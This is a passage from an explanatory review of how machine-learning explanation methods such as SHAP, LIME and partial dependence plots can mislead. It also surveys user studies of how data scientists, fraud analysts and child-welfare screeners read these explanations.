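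A chart of these values could suggest that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. The model does predict a lower risk for patients who ate more at breakfast, and among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. But the two are unrelated among patients in general, and eating more wouldn't prevent the disease. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Comparing people with the same value of a collider creates an association between causes that are otherwise unrelated.

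Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, calculates the importance of breakfast as if someone had set the glucose level directly, which removes the false association and gives breakfast no importance. The analyst has to know that breakfast and diabetes affect glucose, not the other way round, and generally can't learn this from the table alone. Testing each input separately would also show that breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, but it could miss combinations such as "A high, B low".

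Interpreting partial dependence plots requires the same kind of knowledge. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a result by Zhao and Hastie that such a plot estimates a causal effect if the other inputs meet the back-door criterion. Roughly, these inputs must account for the common causes of the plotted input and the target, and none may be a consequence of the plotted input. Breakfast affects glucose, so a plot for breakfast fails this criterion if the model also uses glucose.

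Including a consequence of a feature as another input can also hide part of the feature's real effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show direct effects on the model's output. Suppose a network predicts jitter as 0.2 × voltage + 0.5 × temperature, and each extra unit of voltage heats the chip by 0.8 units. The partial dependence curve for voltage has a slope of 0.2 because it keeps temperature fixed. But if an engineer lowered the chip's voltage by one unit, the chip would also cool, and the predicted jitter would fall by 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, three times as much.

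### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Knittel and colleagues built their tool to help engineers decide which of 11,480 possible combinations of three inputs to test. They ask for separate significance tests before anyone generalises from what the tool shows. Ragodos and colleagues likewise recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses for later study.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this use. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average Shapley values. Both versions of the values found more of the 40 genes than a random ranking would, and the conditional version did best because it shared credit among correlated genes. Such a ranking would help a biologist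 with the budget to test 50 genes choose which ones to test. However, the simulation had no unmeasured causes, so rankings for real drug responses could be less reliable.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that an accurate model can support conclusions about associations if the analyst chooses an explanation method that estimates a clearly defined property of the data. Their example uses Portuguese students' grades in mathematics and Portuguese, on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear regression predicted that a student with one extra point in Portuguese would score 0.77 points higher in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network with all the available inputs reduced the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights measures the association between the two grades.

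Freiesleben and colleagues solve this with a conditional partial dependence plot, which averages the network's predictions over realistic rows for each Portuguese grade. Apley objected to averaging over nearby real rows because it mixes in the effects of correlated inputs. That mixing is appropriate when the question is how the two grades are related. The plot also needs a measure of uncertainty. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that even with one, the plot shows only associations unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

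Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why better models and better explanations don't remove the need for those assumptions. Testing a model means comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and testing an explanation means comparing it with the model. Neither test checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the process behind its training data produces outcomes. In the breakfast example, the model and the explanation could both be perfect, and the assumptions would still be needed.

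This argument is about causes and mechanisms, so it doesn't rule out Freiesleben and colleagues' conclusions about associations. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest how a process might work, but they think even such a hypothesis needs some support from outside the model, such as an established theory, evidence from a similar system or a practical way to test it.

### What a test requires

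The engineer needs to test an association on rows that weren't used to find it. In the voter survey, for example, Knittel and colleagues found that 84% of the women in their filter voted for Trump, compared with 29.7% of all other respondents. They applied Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a large difference would be if group and vote were unrelated. The p-value was far below 0.001, but it is valid only for a group chosen in advance, and the researchers had found this one by looking at the same respondents' votes. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it may have exaggerated it.

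The full survey covered 138,929 registered voters, and Knittel and colleagues used the 4,913 in its nationally representative part. They could have run a cleaner test by applying the finished filter to the other 134,016, if those respondents had answered the same questions. This would have shown whether the pattern held among people whose answers weren't used to find it, though a claim about the whole country would still need a representative sample.

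The new rows must also come from the population the claim is about. Rows held out from one laboratory's table can't show that a pattern applies to chips from another factory. There must be enough new rows, too. If the engineer expects 40% of chips that meet a condition to exceed the jitter limit, compared with 18% of the others, testing about 63 chips in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

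Testing a causal claim requires an experiment on real chips. The engineer could randomly assign chips to a cooler or a hotter test, keep the other settings the same and compare the jitter. Random assignment keeps the noisy bench from getting mostly hot chips. If the claim is that heat matters only when the carrier level is low, the experiment needs hot and cool chips at both low and high carrier levels.

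Experiments on patients or voters are often impossible, so an analyst has to state which variables affect which, adjust for common causes and avoid adjusting for consequences. The conclusion depends on having measured all the important common causes, and agreement between models can't show that this was done. The timing of the measurements can sometimes rule out a causal claim without any statistics. One condition in the voter survey was the belief that the Trump administration's trade policies would help the economy. The survey took place in 2018, so that opinion about an administration that began in 2017 can't have caused a vote in 2016.

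## What happens when readers are tested on these displays?

An analyst runs a significance test, or compares a subset with its complement, only after doubting a pattern. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company to see whether two popular kinds of chart raise such doubts.

### Faults in the census data

The models used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants saw the curves and bars of an additive model, and five saw SHAP charts of LightGBM, the boosted-tree program. Both models were right about 90% of the time on test data. Participants got a printed tutorial, explored the data and answered ten questions. Six of the questions concerned problems that other data scientists had described in interviews:

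| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Explanations of 20 misclassified rows are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For some people, the age column holds the average age, 38, in place of the real one | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns both record education | 3 of 11 |
| The ranges for weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
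| One type of employer appears under three names, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |

A data scientist can doubt a model from 1994 without looking at any chart. But the last four problems are faults in the columns themselves, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 possible cases, even with lenient marking. Each question pointed to the affected column, and any sign of confusion or wish for more testing counted as noticing.

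The fault in the ages shows that a chart can represent a model correctly and still leave readers unaware of errors in the data. The researchers had changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, and for nobody else. The models therefore learned that being 38 goes with a high income, and the charts for age accurately showed a spike there. Only a reader who asked why income should jump at 38 and drop again at 39 could tell that the data was wrong. One participant accepted the spike: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

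On average, participants rated how confident they were that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. But 11 people are too few for precise estimates. Everyone also had charts, so the study can't show whether participants would have noticed more or fewer faults without them.

### Explanations that made no sense

Kaur, Nori and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw still images from the same tools. For about half, the researchers rearranged the column names on the importance charts so that the inputs that mattered least appeared to matter most.

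These readers were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But they rated the explanations no less reasonable, voiced suspicions no more often, and considered the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it.

Many readers didn't know what the charts showed. Each chart had an axis for a score, such as the SHAP value, and the survey asked what that axis represented. For charts of a single row, 5.6% of participants described it accurately, and 1.9% did for curves and for charts of the whole model. About half didn't understand the axis at all, and often mistook the score for the model's prediction or the recorded income class.

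Readers of the additive model's charts answered more questions correctly than readers of the SHAP charts, and with less effort. That could be due to the type of explanation or to the way each program draws its charts, since both differed between the groups. Readers with more machine learning experience tended to read the charts better and to be more cautious about deployment.

### Better answers without the tools

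In 2024, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, whose Titanic example came up earlier, ran an experiment that included a group without ready-made explanations. They divided 119 practitioners into five groups and reused the census data with the faulty ages and the duplicated education column. Participants worked in an online notebook and answered the same five multiple-choice questions: which input to drop, which age range was most likely to have a high income, what the model had predicted for one person, why it had misclassified another, and which change would turn a prediction of low income into one of high income.

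| Group | Model | People | Correct answers | Minutes | Effort (1 to 7) | Hints opened (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in explanations | XGBoost | 25 | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Additive model's charts | Additive model | 24 | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | LightGBM | 25 | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | Additive model | 22 | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | LightGBM | 23 | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

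The group without tools scored about 17 percentage points higher than the other four groups combined, or a little less than one extra question out of five. A rough 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is 9 to 24 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The four tool groups together got 42% right, only slightly more than expected from guessing. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so someone who picked at random would get 40% right on average.

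### Did people settle for a plausible answer?

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues explain the result by satisficing, in which people with limited time and attention stop looking once they find an answer that seems good enough. A finished chart gives them such an answer within seconds. The group without tools had to find or write code before seeing anything comparable, which kept them thinking about the problem longer.

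The questions were designed to catch this behaviour. One showed a bar chart of each input's contribution for one person, with the model's prediction cut off. The correct answer was that the model predicted a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One wrong option drew on the chart's appearance, since the intercept, the model's starting value, had a large negative bar. Another drew on a common belief about marriage and income, since the person had never married. The third claimed that the negative contributions were larger in total.

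The published counts make it possible to see which kinds of wrong answer became more common:

| Answer | No built-in explanations | Four tool groups | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 42% | 40% |
| Wrong but plausible | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| Wrong and not plausible | 6% | 15% | 20% |

More than half of the extra errors are in the bottom row, among options that the researchers had not designed to be tempting. If the tools mainly led people to accept plausible answers, most of these errors should be in the middle row. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues distinguish satisficing from choosing at random, and the tool groups' answers are close to what random choice would produce. Some participants probably accepted whatever stood out in a chart. Others may have hurried through the questions without using the charts much.

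Users of the two interactive tools, the Explanation Dashboard and the What-If Tool, were about as quick and as inaccurate as readers of still charts, but they reported more effort and opened more than twice as many hints. The researchers had expected the interactive tools to do better, because clicking and filtering might make people slow down. One participant called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". Kaur, Conrad and colleagues conclude that readers of the still charts stopped thinking because the charts seemed so clear that there was no need to look further, while users of the interactive tools stopped because the tools were so tiring that they wanted to be done with them.

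Experience with machine learning didn't protect against this, though people who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to pick the option suggested by the look of the chart. Participants with more correct answers tended to be less confident in them. The correlation was weak (−0.25), but it is consistent with the overconfidence that Chromik and colleagues found among readers of SHAP tables.

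### How much weight can the result bear?

The group without tools still had access to explanations. Its notebook included code for importance scores and for the raw values of partial dependence curves, plus a link to a program that explains single predictions. For the question about the cropped chart, the hint contained the chart itself. Participants in this group opened three of the five hints on average. The experiment therefore compares explanations people were given immediately with explanations they had to look for, so it is better evidence about effort than about the value of SHAP or additive models.

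The times are also imprecise. In the group without tools, the average was 20 minutes and the standard deviation was 17, so some people must have taken much longer than others, perhaps because they took breaks. "Five times faster" is therefore only a rough description, although the tool groups' averages were all short.

Everyone received $25 regardless of their score. With more at stake, participants might have looked longer at the charts. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues mention an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with help from an AI system. Varying the pay and the difficulty of the explanations reduced overreliance on the system.

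The researchers recruited through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists, and accepted anyone who rated their own experience with machine learning at 2 or more out of 7. Some people may have exaggerated their experience. If they were spread evenly across the groups, they would lower every group's scores without creating a gap between groups. But they could have contributed to the gap if they dropped out more often in the group without tools, where the work was harder. The final groups were similar in size, which is weak evidence against this.

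None of the five groups saw a neural network. People would probably read SHAP charts just as hastily if the charts explained one, but the experiment can't show how much the scores would differ.

### Longer sessions with SHAP

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also used SHAP, but in individual video interviews that averaged 68 minutes. The 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explored the Titanic data and an XGBoost model while thinking aloud, then answered ten multiple-choice questions. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%. With so few people and a standard deviation of about 17 points in each group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

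Novices spent longer on the tutorial than experts, studied each chart and returned to it before answering. Experts started from ideas about the data, looked closely at one chart of each kind and skimmed the rest. They often wrote their own code or relied on their first impressions. Many experts preferred the denser charts, which novices found cluttered. Several experts noticed signs of problems in the data or the model and took them as a reason to distrust SHAP, which had revealed them. Only two correctly attributed the problems to the data or the model rather than to SHAP.

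These scores suggest that readers can do better than the near-guessing results of 2024. Participants had an interviewer who prompted them to explain their thinking, and they spent about a third of the session, more than 20 minutes, exploring SHAP charts. The SHAP group in the earlier experiment spent under five minutes on its questions. But the percentages aren't directly comparable because the data and questions differed. There was also no group without SHAP, and people with only the raw table might have scored just as well, especially since the fate of the Titanic's passengers is widely known.

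Even under these conditions, one novice recalled from a SHAP curve that men were more likely to survive than women, when women were in fact far more likely to survive. The novice concluded that the prediction for one passenger fitted this reversed pattern.

Naqvi and colleagues also found that online samples can be unreliable. They first recruited on Reddit and LinkedIn, where they attracted 400 people with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, most of them turned out to know much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the session. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. The 2024 experiment recruited through similar public channels, but one of its questions gives the current year as 2022, so participants probably took part before such help was common. Researchers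 running online experiments today can't assume that participants work without AI unless they watch them.

### Tests with neural networks

Two other experiments did test readers on a neural network. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 crowd workers received three models in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. The researchers analysed answers from the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort. The tree was shown as a flow chart, and the other two as worksheets with a blank for every multiplication and sum. The experiment therefore tested whether people could follow a calculation, not whether they could read histograms or SHAP bars.

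Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one row. They then saw the same row with one input slightly changed and had to give the model's answer for the changed row. They could still see their completed worksheet but had no blanks for a second calculation. Guessing would give 50% on both tasks.

| Model | Correct for the first row | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
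| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that people could trace the network's output but couldn't reliably answer the what-if question. The first half of that conclusion is generous, because if every participant either found the right answer or flipped a coin, a score of 60% on tracing the output means that only about 20% found it. For the what-if question, the share would be 7%. On its own, the what-if result would be slightly better than guessing, with a p-value of about 0.03, but the researchers corrected for 28 tests, which raised the value to 0.78.

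One of the published worksheets shows what the participants missed. The row had a = −85 and b = −17, and the what-if question changed a to −89. The network used ReLU units, which are off when their weighted sum is negative. All three units in the second layer were off. One had a sum of −0.83 whatever the input, and the other two had sums of about −221 and −85. Lowering a by 4 makes those two sums more negative, so all three units stay off and the answer remains "no". A reader who understood the units could have seen this without recalculating. The worksheet contained all the necessary numbers, but nothing in it indicated which ones determined the answer.

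The networks were tiny. The paper describes one hidden layer of three units, although the sample worksheet has two such layers, and the tables had two to five inputs. Some participants still needed more than half an hour for the calculation. Checking a network with 42 inputs this way would be impractical, which is a good reason to use charts, provided that people can read them.

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers could use LIME and SHAP charts to predict a network's output. They trained the network to sort areas in the Boston housing data into low, medium and high prices, using five inputs. Of 46 readers with a technical background, 24 saw LIME charts and 22 saw SHAP charts. Each reader studied three explained rows, one from each price class, then predicted the network's output for two new rows.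 The network misclassified both, so readers had to anticipate its mistakes.

Readers gave the right answer in 35 of 92 cases (38%), compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three classes. They then saw explanations of other rows close to the border between classes, including some that the network had misclassified, and answered the same questions about the same two rows again. This time 54 of the 92 answers were right (59%). The improvement is encouraging, but no comparison group answered twice without seeing the new examples, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from them.

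Some errors came from how the charts were drawn. The SHAP charts used a different scale for each row, so bars could be long even when every contribution was small. Several readers compared bar lengths across charts and overestimated the small contributions. Readers also misjudged their own progress. In an earlier task, 15 of 20 people said they had found the first of two rows harder, but none of these 15 had answered the questions about the second row correctly.

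### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

A simpler model doesn't guarantee that people notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the models and apartments to keep the predictions almost always the same across groups, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

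In the first experiment, with 1,250 crowd workers, people who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though, on ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

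The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. The global pattern failed for this row, and the formula showed why. Yet people who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

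Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who saw the formula guessed well, so they started from a number that was too high. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and showing the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, the harm returned even without the guessing step, except among people warned that the apartment was unusual, so anchoring on the guesses can't be the whole explanation.

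### When the displays helped

The crowd workers with the two-input formula could predict the model's output directly from the display, by multiplying and adding. Slack and colleagues' flow charts worked for a similar reason, since readers could follow the branches again after an input changed. VisPilot also guided analysts through filters successfully on a task that matched its design. Readers did much worse when they had to notice something the display didn't highlight, such as a third bathroom or a spike at age 38.

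Kaur, Nori and colleagues cite Gamut, the tool for additive models, as evidence that interactivity matters for data scientists' understanding and satisfaction. The contrast with the 2024 experiment is smaller than it seems, because the Gamut study had no group that worked without the tool. A display can prompt useful questions without raising test scores. Gamut is also simpler than the tools in the 2024 experiment, which spread many functions over several tabs or panels.

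A comparison group can change how impressive a result looks. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), 796 crowd workers compared pairs of models and judged which would predict the prices of New York Airbnb listings more accurately. One model in each pair was trained on New York data and the other on Los Angeles data, so the New York model was the right choice. Every participant saw bars for the importance of each input, but for one group the bars showed random numbers, as a placebo.

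| Bars | 19 numeric columns | With eight more columns | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Ridge and lasso are linear regressions, and their bars came straight from the model. SHAP explained a separate black-box model. SHAP's overall score of 61.6% is almost 12 points better than guessing but only 7 points better than the placebo, and most of that advantage came from the larger table. Dinu and colleagues think people with random bars may have picked the model with the smaller error on each listing. That rule was right for six of the ten listings in the larger table, which matches the placebo group's 60.2%. Ridge regression's genuine bars did worse than random ones on that table, perhaps because they drew attention away from the error.

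SHAP did help in the larger table, where participants compared two models side by side and only had to decide which was better. They had a better basis for judgement than the participants who tried to predict a network's mistakes from three examples. Even this positive result may not carry over to a fraud investigator who has to explain one decision by one network.

The newer evidence also depends on the task. In Naqvi and colleagues' 2026 study, novices did well after a tutorial and a long, supervised look at the charts. Naqvi and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which explanations that anticipated people's misconceptions improved their decision-making skills. A standard SHAP chart, by contrast, looks the same whatever its reader believes.

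Readers' knowledge of the subject also matters. In the 2020 survey, one participant with only two months' experience in machine learning worried about the spike in the age curve because the model did not account for people in their late thirties getting older, an objection that requires no training in SHAP. But in a trial run, Jalali and colleagues found that people interpreted labels such as "crime rate" by what they already believed about house prices, and paid less attention to the explanation. The researchers therefore renamed the columns F1 to F5. This made for a cleaner test of the charts, but it prevented participants from using the kind of subject knowledge that an engineer or a clinician would use to question them.

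## What is known about domain analysts in particular?

Most participants in the experiments so far were data scientists, crowd workers or students. Domain analysts, such as chip engineers and fraud investigators, know more about the data in the table than those participants did, and usually less about the model. Researchers have tested far fewer domain analysts, partly because of how developers usually evaluate their tools.

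### A case study and a few experts

A typical paper on a visual analytics tool contains a case study, in which the developers try the tool on a data set, and comments from a few experts. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 evaluations from 2012 to 2020 in which people used interactive machine learning tools. The median number of participants was six. In 65% of the evaluations, researchers collected only qualitative evidence, such as interviews and observations, while 26% combined this with measurements and 9% used measurements alone. Sperrle and colleagues left out many less thorough papers, most often because the developers had written the use cases themselves without expert feedback or had paid no attention to how the expert worked with the tool.

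Tests with people seem to be even rarer in research on explanation methods in general. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a research database, of which only 128 (0.7%) contained a test with people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", but their published search terms don't cover "user study", one of the most common names for such a test. They calculate that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

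The 128 tests also varied in quality. In 13 of the papers, the researchers didn't say how many people took part, and some tests had only two or three experts. Many researchers just asked people whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

### One expert and the chip cards

Knittel and colleagues presented an early version of Visual Neural Decomposition, and its results for the chip data, to one expert, a research fellow at the company that supplied the data. He was impressed and confident that the tool would help engineers find problematic conditions, but said the stacked histograms take some time to understand. He asked for a filter on value ranges, an adjustable threshold, and a way to set aside rows that a clear pattern already explains. The developers added the filter and the threshold, along with the coverage strips, and left the last request for future work.

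The requests are the most valuable part of this feedback, because someone who knows the work can quickly see which step is missing. The praise is harder to interpret, because the expert formed his opinion before the tool had the range filter, its main safeguard. His company also paid for part of the research, and the developers had drawn up their requirements with an expert from the industry. An engineer outside the project might have been less enthusiastic.

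A small test can still reveal a common problem. If 30% of engineers would mistake the length of a bar for a number of rows, a test with one engineer would miss this 70% of the time, but a test with six would miss it only 12% of the time (0.7⁶). But the mistake can only show up if the engineers read the charts themselves. Here the developers presented the findings, so we can't tell from the expert's comments whether an engineer would have reached the same ones. Knittel and colleagues also don't report whether anyone later traced the conditions to a fault in the chip.

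Favourable comments may be weak evidence that an explanation is correct. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested an assistant that teaches chess and concluded that most explanations, whatever their quality, make users more satisfied. Teaching chess differs greatly from testing chips, but the result is a reason to measure what people do with an explanation as well as whether they like it.

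### Three fraud analysts, two conclusions

Two experiments measured the decisions of working fraud analysts. Both used payments from a large online retailer, where a random forest scores each payment for risk. The system automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review those in between.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) recruited three professional analysts who already used the system. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 payments with each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is made for tree-based models. Each explanation listed the six most important inputs, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green.

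| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

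The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy, although the gain was not statistically significant. The analysts liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one input appeared in about 90% of its explanations.

Jesus and colleagues had chosen the payments so that half were fraudulent. In the real review queue, about 15% are. We can estimate what difference this makes by keeping the error rates in the table and changing only the mix of payments:

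accuracy = 0.15 × share of fraud caught + 0.85 × share of legitimate payments approved

This gives about 77% for data only, 72% with the score, and 78–80% with explanations. The figures with explanations are now slightly higher than the figure for data only, although no decisions have changed. Analysts who saw less fraud might also decide differently.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and payments they hadn't seen. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, each condition had 500 payments, and analysts could pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The experiment also included two placebos, one listing random inputs and the other irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

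The researchers measured success in money. They assumed that approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs the retailer $300, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud, and that declining a legitimate payment of $100 costs an expected $80 in present and future sales. They divided the total loss by the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned, counting each legitimate $100 as $400 because the customer may return.

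| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
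| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

Now the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations slowed them down again without significantly changing the revenue lost, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any row of the table, but would lose about 13% of the revenue if all payments were the same size, which is more than the analysts lost in any row.

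The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With the placebos, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the information on the screen as much worse. So they could tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, contrary to what the chess study might suggest, but this didn't help them make better decisions.

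Part of the speed result depends on an assumption by Amarasinghe and colleagues, who added ten minutes for each payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. The score cut the share of such payments from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The assumption has less effect on the slowdown from SHAP, accounting for about 6 of the 16 extra seconds.

Only three analysts took part, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. Each condition also had only about 75 fraudulent payments, so the drop in fraud caught, from 49% to around 39%, could be chance. The experiment is better evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one, which it could have missed. Because the researchers changed so much at once, nobody can say why the score hurt accuracy in one experiment and improved it in the other.

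In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted inputs compared with past decisions. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) had already described a display close to what they wanted, which showed past cases with similar explanations. Fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank found it useful and easy to use.

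### Screeners who overrule the model

Child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect, objected to a display of similar cases. They said their profession discourages judging a family by past cases that look alike, because it can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Sibyl*). Their county was introducing a lasso regression with 461 inputs that scores each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of being removed from home within two years.

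Zytek and colleagues spent a year working with screeners on a tool that explains this score, then tested the tool with 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists. Participants read real case descriptions with the names changed, saw the score and the explanations, and decided whether to investigate. Suh's search terms would miss this paper because its abstract calls the tests "user studies".

| | Screeners | Other participants |
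|---|---|---|
| Found the list of SHAP values helpful | 91.8% of cases | 90.7% of cases |
| Found the what-if panel helpful | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Found the charts of past cases with the same score helpful | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Said the model influenced them "a lot" or "a great deal" | 15.6% | 46.4% |

Nobody listed the ranking of inputs for the whole model as helpful. The screeners had a few minutes per case and wanted to know about the child involved, and they showed almost no interest in the model itself. That is reasonable for their job, but it means they would rarely look at the displays that could show that a pattern is only local.

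The screeners relied on the model much less than the outsiders did. One outsider had "no idea" what was going on in a case and left the decision entirely to the model. But relying less on a model helps only when the model is wrong. The inputs in this test were synthetic, so there were no real outcomes, and Zytek and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone decided well.

The screeners' most common reason for trusting the score, given in 10 of the answers, was that it agreed with their own intuition. In earlier sessions without explanations, teams had tended to ignore the score when it disagreed with them. A model used in this way can confirm a screener's judgement but seldom correct it. In at least one case, though, a surprisingly high score led a team to take another look at a family's history.

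Subject knowledge also helped one participant spot a strange pattern. The chart showed missing birth dates for two parents as lowering the risk, "which I can't imagine is protective", the participant said. The model was a linear regression, which many researchers consider easy to interpret, but its simple formula didn't help because the inputs caused the confusion.

### Three explanations for one suspicion

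Fraud experts at the Dutch insurer Achmea were much less sceptical. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) built two dashboards to explain the predictions of a model that flags suspicious sick-leave policies. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each, and the dashboards showed input contributions, partial dependence curves and short rules.

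The three methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Yet the company's data science teams and the five fraud experts who saw the results readily trusted the explanations and didn't question them, "even when provoked". The fraud experts also interpreted the explanations as causal. Collaris and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the same kind of overconfidence that Chromik and colleagues found in readers of SHAP tables.

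The explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong, since contributions and curves measure different things. Most of the curves were nearly flat because the forests relied on several inputs acting together. But an investigator who accepts all three explanations as the reason for a suspicion has three different reasons, and may follow up the wrong one. The paper describes the experts' reactions only briefly, without scores or timings, so it documents the problem but not how common it is.

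Experience may even have made the explanations more convincing. Achmea estimated that up to 5% of its policies were fraudulent, or about 2,000 of the 40,000 in the table, but only 129 had a fraud label. The model could learn only from the kinds of fraud the company already caught. An experienced investigator would probably recognise those patterns and find them sensible, but would have no way of noticing the kinds of fraud that were missing.

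Some patterns came from the way the company stored its data. It used placeholders such as 9999 for missing values, which led to conditions like "fraud when the duration of sickness is less than 50 years". That condition meant that somebody had recorded a duration. A fraud expert can see that 50 years is absurd, but needs to know about the placeholder to interpret the condition.

### Doctors and the missing comparison

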